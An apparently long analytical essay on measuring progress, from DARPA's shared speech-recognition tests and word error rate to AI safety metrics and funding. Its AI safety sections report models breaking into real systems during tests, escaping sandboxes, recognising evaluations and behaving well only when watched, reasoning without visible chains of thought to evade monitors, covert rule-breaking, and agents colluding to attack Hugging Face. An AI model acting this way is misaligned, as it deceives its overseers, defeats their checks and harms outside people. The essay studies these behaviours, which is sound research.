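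The advisers also specified that the system should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, misunderstood 5% with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Reddy, who led the group that built Harpy, wrote in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that this was a rare case of a five-year prediction in AI that came true on time and within budget.

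Others, including some of DARPA's own managers, thought the programme had failed. The planners had not fully specified the tests at the start, and the teams ended up with tasks of very different difficulty. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of about 33 possible next words at each point in a sentence. A rival system from the company BBN had to choose among nearly 200, and it understood only 44% of its sentences. Nobody could tell from these results how much of the gap came from the systems and how much from the tasks.

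DARPA did not fund the programme's second five years. The programme had a numerical target and a deadline, but it lacked a success metric because people hadn't agreed in advance on how to test whether it met the target. However, J.C.R. Licklider, one of its advisers, thought the programme had met its main objectives and ended because it had no impressive device to show. If he was right, a better test might not have kept it funded.

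The programme's most important result was a method that the 1971 target did not mention. James Baker, a student at Carnegie Mellon, built a system called Dragon that treated speech as a problem in statistics and had very little built-in knowledge of language. In 1974 Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69% for the university's previous system. Most later speech recognisers used the same kind of statistical model, and in 1997 the company that James and Janet Baker had founded launched a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

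### The common task method

DARPA began funding speech recognition on a large scale again in 1984. The National Research Council says that, because of the earlier dispute, managers and researchers now agreed on the tests in detail. Liberman dates the revival to 1986 and gives most of the credit to Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager who made evaluation central to the programme. Liberman calls the approach the common task method. In speech recognition it worked roughly like this:

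1. DARPA and the researchers chose a task, such as transcribing spoken questions about naval ships, and a scoring rule.
2. A neutral body had people record and transcribe a large amount of speech. This was the National Bureau of Standards, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
3. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts to develop its system with.
4. NIST kept other recordings back. At test time it gave the teams the sound but not the transcripts.
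5. The teams returned their systems' output, and a program scored it.
6. The teams met to compare scores and explain their methods, then started again with new test recordings and often a harder task.

The hidden recordings stopped teams from choosing sentences that suited their systems. In 1987 NIST also had three people speak 30 sentences each to the systems in person. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that NIST used a statistical procedure to choose the material for its 1998 tests on broadcast news.

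Some researchers resented this at first. Liberman recalls complaints that it was like being back in first grade, with constant tests. But researchers could run the scoring program themselves, and people who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Groups that DARPA didn't fund also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI.

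*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) even says that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. I doubt the tests explain all the new money. The 1984 funding was part of a much larger computing programme that DARPA had promoted partly as an answer to competition from Japan. The tests probably did more to sustain the funding, because managers could show their superiors a falling error rate. Speech and language researchers had nearly continuous government support for the next three decades, although Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reports that DARPA's speech funding declined in the late 1990s.

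### Word error rate

The usual score is the word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with a human transcript and counts the words that the system got wrong (substitutions), missed (deletions) or added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

Suppose someone says "please send the two new reports to Karen by noon", and the system writes "please send the new reports to Karen and buy noon". It missed "two", added "and" and replaced "by" with "buy", which makes three errors in ten words, or 30%. A system that adds many words can score above 100%.

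NIST's program did this automatically. It also listed which words a system confused and estimated whether a result was likely due to chance, according to ISIP's *NIST Scoring*, a guide from a speech research group. Teams could therefore see how they ranked and where to improve their systems.

The word error rate treats all words as equally important. A system that drops "not" from "the flight is not cancelled" has an error rate of only 20%, but it reverses the meaning. The rate also depends heavily on the task. In the late 1980s a Carnegie Mellon system called Sphinx had an error rate of about 4% on the naval questions when a strict grammar limited which word could come next. With a looser grammar the rate was 6%, and with no grammar it was 29%. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same rules, and the teams of the 1970s had no shared rules.

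A much harder task was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers that researchers recorded in the early 1990s. People interrupt each other, mumble and leave sentences unfinished. These are some of the best-known results:

| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Among the best available | About 43% |
| 2011 | Microsoft, first large deep neural network | 16.1% |
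| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

The results from 2011 onwards all come from the same set of test calls, which NIST had used in 2000. Professional transcribers got about 5% to 6% of the words wrong, depending on how carefully they worked.

Liberman's general rule is that the error rate on a shared task falls by a fixed percentage each year until it levels off, mostly through many small improvements. Measured from 1995, the Switchboard error rate fell by an average of about 9% a year. But it fell by 17% a year between 2011 and 2017, after researchers adopted deep neural networks, so progress was less steady than the rule suggests.

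### Donoho's case for shared tasks

In 2017, Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, called the common task method, combined with a focus on accurate prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He wrote that the fields in which machine learning had succeeded were essentially those that had applied the method systematically. His examples included machine translation, fingerprint recognition and reading printed text.

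In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) argues that a field moves fastest when researchers compete on scored challenges, share their data, and share code that others can rerun at once. Progress is noticeably slower if one of the three is missing. He also thinks that other techniques, given similar investment and the same way of working, could have produced many of the same advances if deep learning had never taken off.

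The mechanism is plausible because someone who hears of a better method can run it the same day, check the score and try to improve it, which is the kind of learning from feedback that Nelson thought progress required. But Donoho mostly gives examples of success. Shared tasks are easiest to set up where the problem is already well defined and data are plentiful, and such fields might have moved quickly anyway. Computers also became much more powerful over the same decades. Speech recognition is better evidence than most of his examples because researchers in the same field worked both with and without shared tests, though computers and statistical methods changed there too.

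### What the scores missed

Shared tests can discourage unusual ideas. A new approach often does worse at first than one that many teams have refined for years, and a team that needs a good score on the next test has little reason to try it. The National Research Council found that successful techniques spread quickly to every participant, but warned that this may have narrowed the range of approaches. Neural networks may be an example. A few speech researchers were using them around 1990, but most of the field stayed with other statistical models for another 20 years. Slow computers and small datasets may explain much of that delay. Once neural networks scored better, the shared tests helped persuade the field to adopt them within a few years.

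A test also becomes less informative as people reuse it. Suppose 20 teams enter equally good systems, each with a true error rate of 5%, in a test of 1,000 words. If luck affects each team separately, the winner will have a measured error rate of about 3.7% by chance alone. Longer tests reduce this problem, and new recordings prevent teams from fitting their systems to the old ones. Yet in 2017, researchers were still reporting results on the Switchboard calls from the 2000 test.

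Even an honest benchmark score may not hold in other settings. ISIP reported in a slide from 2000 that systems typically did two to four times worse in the field than in evaluations, so a 10% error rate in an evaluation could mean 20% to 40% in use. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google wrote in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021) that some systems with impressive benchmark results still struggle to generalise to other uses. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap that a single overall score would have hidden.

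Translation was harder to score because a sentence has many correct translations. In 2002 IBM researchers introduced BLEU, an automatic score based on how many words and short phrases a translation shares with human ones. It made testing cheap, which Pierce's committee had been unable to do. But a correct translation can score poorly if its wording differs from the human versions. For example, "they postponed the meeting" and "the meeting was put off" mean the same thing but share only two words. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues reported that the system human judges ranked first in a recent NIST evaluation came only sixth on BLEU, so a team that trusted the score could have rejected the better system.

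### Why the method suited speech

Scoring a speech recognition system cost almost nothing once people had transcribed the recordings. A team could try hundreds of changes in the time it takes to run one 18-month Alzheimer's trial. The transcripts also provided a known right answer, at least until systems became about as accurate as the transcribers. After that, when a system's output differed from the transcript, it was hard to tell which was wrong.

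Researchers had good reasons to want a high score, but the hidden recordings limited how much they could inflate it. The software also processed a recording in the same way whether or not it was part of a test, which is not true of every AI model that safety researchers now test.

The task allowed DARPA to create these conditions. For about ten years before the revival, researchers also had a statistical method that could improve with more data and faster computers. DARPA could probably have used the same tests in 1966 to show, more cheaply and clearly than Pierce's committee did, that the systems were not getting much better.

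## What AI safety measures as progress

Speech researchers could score a transcript by checking it against the words the speaker was known to have said, but AI safety has no such answer key for its main goal. Most people in the field want AI systems to become much more powerful without causing a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system its developers can no longer control. If no catastrophe happens, it is hard to tell whether anyone prevented one.

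A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90%. If the risk were 0.1% a year, it would be about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1, even though the two risks differ tenfold. NASA had a similar problem with its 99.9% target for bringing crews home, but it could test the spacecraft it was going to fly. Safety researchers also want to know about systems that nobody has built yet, and methods that work on today's models may fail on them.

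Near misses are easier to count. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch containing the fourth, so the company widened it to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

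Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this is a poor measure of the risk because the model probably had no chance to attack anyone in most of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on when it gave Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, a hacking challenge. In 9 of the 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A more useful rate would divide the number of incidents by the number of opportunities for an incident, which researchers can rarely count.

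### Four kinds of measure

Researchers can't measure the outcome directly, so they use roughly four kinds of proxy: behaviour on tests, resistance to misuse, understanding of a model's internals, and expert judgement of overall risk.

AI safety researchers most often measure progress with tests of behaviour. They put a model in an invented situation and count how often it lies, flatters the user or breaks a rule. These tests are cheap and repeatable, so a developer can run them after every change, much as speech recognition teams did under the common task method. The tests can reveal bad behaviour, but they are less reliable for ruling it out.

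To measure resistance to misuse, testers try to make a model help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. In 2025 the institute reported that the time its testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Hours of expert effort are a useful measure of progress, but they depend on who is attacking, and a new trick could cut the time back to minutes without any change in the model. AISI's testers also eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

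Interpretability research studies a model's internals to find out what it is computing, instead of relying on what it writes. Its results are hard to score because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary model. One solution is to train a model so that researchers know the answer in advance. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. Jonas and Kording had likewise tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood. However, an aim that researchers train into a model may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

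Expert judgement combines all of this evidence with arguments about what a model could do and what would stop it. It comes closest to what people want to know, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

### The "Safetywashing" study

Larger and better-trained models are better at almost everything, so a rising safety score may simply reflect a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) investigated how often this happens. The title refers to presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

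They started with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more. A standard method called principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. Each model's capability score is its total on that combination:

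capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here each *z* is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the set of scores. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, while a very small version of Qwen 1.5 scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and used Spearman's correlation to compare that ranking with the models' capability ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety, the correlation is 0.9.

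Two popular tests of alignment had high correlations with capability. The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. Scores on both tests were also closely related to the amount of computing used to train a model, so a developer could probably raise them just by training a bigger one.

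About half of the safety benchmarks examined across all areas largely tracked models' general ability, though tests of resistance to jailbreaks mostly did not. More capable models scored as less safe on a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more.

The study has several weaknesses. A safety property can matter even if it improves with general ability, since a model that understands its instructions will make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues reply that safety research should add something beyond what ordinary development would bring. That standard is reasonable, but a correlation between safety and ability scores across finished models can't show whether safety research met it. The companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, in which case the benchmark would look like a test of ability even if the training caused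 all of the improvement in safety.

The sample also had only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and a benchmark near the cut-off could belong on either side of it. A low correlation is easy to achieve, because a benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation close to zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. If funders required one, researchers could design tests that met the requirement without measuring anything useful, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

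In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a more basic problem. Of the 445 language model benchmarks they reviewed, including safety benchmarks, only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Without these methods, a reader can't tell a real improvement from luck.

Ren and colleagues studied what the scores measured, assuming that a model would answer a test question as it would answer any other. This assumption was reasonable because their models were weak, but it was much less safe by 2026.

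### Fewer escapes from a sandbox

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts the scenarios in which a model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did it in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported that month. At face value, this is a 92% fall in a clearly defined kind of bad behaviour.

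The following month, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in one of AISI's own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, can change how the model behaves.

An extreme, made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, but leaves it 78% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, testers will see it leave in 3.1% of them (4% × 78%). Another model that leaves the sandbox 3.1% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test, would get the same score. But the first would be about 25 times as likely to leave the sandbox in real use, assuming it no longer suspected a test.

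Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 resembles the first model. The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests by different organisations, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

Anthropic's estimate of how often evaluation awareness affects a model's choices is lower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the company's method. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine what the model was computing in each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

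This increase is too small to explain much of the fall in the sandbox test. If awareness always prevented bad behaviour and nothing else changed, a rise from 35% to 43% would reduce bad behaviour by only about an eighth. Most of a 92% fall would need another cause, such as better training. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it starts from Mythos 5.1 rather than Mythos 5 and uses audit transcripts rather than the sandbox scenarios.

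cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it makes the behaviour better or worse. Suspicion can plausibly do either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

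Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the setting is fake. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because a model that behaves well only when watched would also behave well then. AISI and Anthropic still disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated.

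Experiments can help separate real improvement from the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI trained the model o3 to follow rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this part of its written reasoning, awareness of being tested reduced covert behaviour and a lack of awareness increased it, so at least some of the improvement probably came from awareness. Anthropic could publish a similar experiment on its sandbox test, which would be more informative than another low percentage.

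Testers can also try to make their tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a model is being tested. Disguising tests will get harder as models become better at noticing small inconsistencies.

### Watching models in use

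Another option is to rely less on tests and monitor what models do in real use. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. However, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

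One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. If a model can form a plan without writing it down, a monitor that reads its reasoning can miss the plan. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how AISI used mathematics problems to test whether models need written reasoning. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

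AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes.

The 45% is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1% because the two figures measure different things. AISI measured how well the model could escape when told to, using a version without safeguards. Anthropic measured how often it went outside the sandbox in ordinary scenarios. By these measures, Mythos 5.2 is less inclined than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox but better than earlier models at escaping unnoticed. Whether that counts as progress depends on how far one trusts Anthropic's measure, the one that evaluation awareness can distort. AISI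 still considers monitoring useful, and its monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Low risk for the wrong reason

Companies have begun to publish overall judgements of risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. By August 2026 the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the full report.

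Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its judgement about misalignment on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as evaluation awareness being more common than Anthropic believes. The chain makes it easier for critics to say which step they doubt. But the ratings are given in words, so two experts who agree on "low" may have very different probabilities in mind.

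METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed several of these reports. In its March review of an earlier one (METR, 2026), it mainly disagreed about evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

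If risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, the conclusion that risk is low will become less reliable with each stronger model, even if alignment does not get worse. This could happen quickly. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

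Outsiders can do little to check such judgements. Jurkovic and colleagues based a fairly light review on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The genome centres could check a rival's work by sequencing the same DNA again, but researchers outside METR and Anthropic have no similar way to check the November findings.

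### Barak's case that alignment is improving

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, was more optimistic. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he wrote that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, "across multiple measures", including how well they follow their developers' written rules. He called the graphs fake because they show his intuitions rather than data.

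Barak thought the most important good news was that models showed little scheming or collusion, so developers could use some models to monitor others. He thought alignment research could no longer depend on human supervision alone and was still improving.

Barak and METR disagree less than they seem to. Barak described a trend, and added that alignment was not improving fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. He listed dishonesty, resistance to attacks and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) as unsolved. METR asked whether the evidence could rule out a serious problem in particular models. Average behaviour can improve while the danger grows. If a model's rate of serious misbehaviour halves but companies give it four times as many opportunities to do serious harm, incidents should double.

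It is harder to tell whether the measures Barak relied on can be trusted. He acknowledged that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already know a lot about their situation. Later events also weakened some of his reassurance. METR found in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident makes it harder to assume that models won't collude, though it doesn't refute the claim that they had improved on average up to March.

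### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, published a list of research priorities. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that AI's capabilities, use and revenues are growing faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. The measures it asks for include:

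- evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities or its misalignment
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk
- benchmarks that better predict how reliable AI agents will be in real use
- harder tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks
- real-world trials of effects on mental health, with a gradual rollout as in medicine
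- counts of how often harms to children occur, such as AI-generated abuse images
- ways to verify oversight when developers leave it to other AI systems.

Some of these would give researchers something close to a clinical endpoint. In an uplift study, they can give some volunteers access to a model and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless version of a dangerous task. If 10% succeed without the model and 20% with it, they need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can also set the threshold in advance, as the FDA did for COVID-19 vaccines. The result would still be a surrogate, because passing a laboratory exercise is much easier than building and using a weapon.

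Better measurement would help less with some other harms, such as AI-generated child abuse images. The Consensus describes the science of preventing these images as comparatively mature, and says the main constraints are setting common standards, getting them adopted and building safeguards that people can't easily remove. Researchers can already count these images, and a more accurate count would not make companies install filters.

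For loss of control, by contrast, researchers have tests for warning signs, such as a model that hides its abilities, but they don't know how well the results predict a catastrophe. Alzheimer's researchers had a similar doubt about amyloid, but they could run an 18-month trial to find out whether removing it helped patients. Nobody can safely run the equivalent trial for loss of control, so researchers will have to judge their tests by how well they predict smaller failures, such as the incidents of July 2026.

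## Whether weak measures limit how much money AI safety can use

Funding for AI safety has grown even though researchers have not agreed on how to measure progress. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, donors gave the field around $9 million in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

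Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is lower, at $351 million, perhaps because it covers fewer kinds of work. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient committed this money to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people), up from $168 million in 2024. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed another $352 million. The rise from $168 million to $1 billion in two years is sixfold, faster than NASA's budget grew at the start of Apollo. But some of these grants cover two or three years, so yearly spending will rise more slowly than commitments.

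Much larger figures are in circulation, but they cover giving to every cause:

| Giver | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donors | 2017 | About $9 million | AI safety |
| Coefficient | 2025 | $351 million | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient | 2026, planned | Over $1 billion | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient | 2026, on track | $2 billion | All causes |
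| Anthropic staff and the OpenAI Foundation | Forecast, per year | $37–100 billion | All causes |

The forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, explains that the lower end comes from Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Donors might spend 10% of that, or $37 billion, a year. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported in October that Anthropic also plans a fund holding 5% of its shares, which would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. But Anthropic says that much of its safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, such as responding to AI's effects on jobs. If donors gave AI safety 5% of the $37 billion, the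 field would get about $1.9 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient plans to commit in 2026. These amounts all depend on share prices, which can fall.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

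These conditions stop Coefficient from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but they don't test whether the research makes AI safer. It would be difficult to write a condition that did. Resolution's stated aim is to speed up progress towards more reliable alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Either would be valuable, but if a project fails, Coefficient will have to judge whether the problem was hard or the research was poor.

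Resolution argues that theoretical research has better feedback than people assume, because it offers more sources of ground truth than raising benchmark scores does. For instance, a computer can check every step of a proof, though not whether the proof's assumptions hold for a real AI system, which may well be the harder question.

### The argument that only measurable research is for sale

Some people doubt that money can buy much alignment research. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, whose managers could measure progress by weighing enriched uranium and setting off a test bomb. Someone who spends $10 million on predictions will get predictions, whether the money goes to good forecasters or to psychics. Similarly, a funder who pays for alignment research will get something called alignment research. Some of it may make AI more dangerous, because improvements in a model's abilities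 are easier to measure and companies reward them. The usual cautionary example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI safely and became one of the companies racing to build stronger models.

This is the strong form of the claim about metrics. Like Apollo, the Manhattan Project is a poor test of it because the project had strong science as well as good measures. Physicists already knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle. Funders also pay for plenty of research whose value they can't measure in advance. The US military funded university physics this way for decades, and cutting that funding appears to have reduced later innovation.

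John Wentworth, an alignment theory researcher, argues that buyers with plenty of money may still be unable to tell who has the knowledge they need. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth supposes that some people probably know which orders a president should give to increase GDP, but the president can't tell them apart from the millions who wrongly claim to know. Another of his essays, *What Money Cannot Buy*, gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. The same year, an English farmer protected his family by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have afforded any treatment in the world, but he had no way to tell the farmer from all the healers who offered something useless.

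A good success metric would have solved the king's problem. He didn't need to understand immunity to compare how many people caught smallpox with and without cowpox, and the US government didn't need to understand mRNA to buy a vaccine that had passed its trial. A metric therefore partly replaces the buyer's expertise. A funder of alignment research has no such trial, so it must become an expert or find one it can trust. That is slow and expensive but possible, so Wentworth's argument supports the weak form of the claim better than the strong one.

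### Superalignment's deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. But the plan had no agreed test of success. The team had to convince other machine learning and safety researchers with evidence and arguments, and those researchers had not settled what would convince them.

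The team did find a useful measure of progress along the way. In its best-known experiment, a much stronger model learned from examples labelled by a weak model, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's potential score the strong model recovered. For example, if the weak model scored 60%, and the strong model scored 75% with the weak model's labels but would have scored 90% with correct ones, it recovered half of the gap. However, a model copying a weaker model's mistakes may behave quite differently from one that is trying to mislead people.

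OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Both its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke it up. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. The team is therefore weak evidence about metrics, much like the Moon programmes that Congress never paid for. The lack of a metric may have made the promise easier to break, since nobody could point to a number that would get worse if the computers went to another team. But a company under commercial pressure might have broken it anyway.

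### Too few people to give the money away

Grantmakers mostly blame a shortage of staff. Julian Hazell, who worked at Coefficient for two and a half years, roughly estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. If they direct $1 billion a year between them, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them, even though they were probably good enough to fund. Hazell could imagine money or ideas becoming the bottleneck one day, but thought the field was far from that point.

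Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

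None of these sources is neutral, since Coefficient was hiring and is 80,000 Hours' main funder. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient when it was still Open Philanthropy, agreed that staff shortages had held back its giving. But when the team looked into what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few projects were excellent and ready to fund. If that was typical, hiring grantmakers to read applications would have helped less than finding people to start projects.

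Grantmakers also recruit founders, suggest new organisations and push existing ones to expand. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows. It now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 fellows, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Grantmakers could see without a measure of alignment that the programme was producing researchers, but they would need one to tell how much safer those researchers have made AI.

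Coefficient has since tried to make each grantmaker more productive. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Within 12 days of first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute, and Resolution's grant took six weeks. These faster approvals show that the field can take the money, but they are weak evidence about its absorptive capacity, which depends on how much good each extra dollar does.

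### Whether judges are scarce because measures are weak

The two explanations may be partly the same. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers use fewer numerical estimates than their colleagues in some other fields. They mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and how similar grants turned out. Judging grants this way takes experience, and funders are reluctant to trust a newcomer with millions of dollars. By contrast, the managers of the Human Genome Project could check each centre's weekly count of finished bases.

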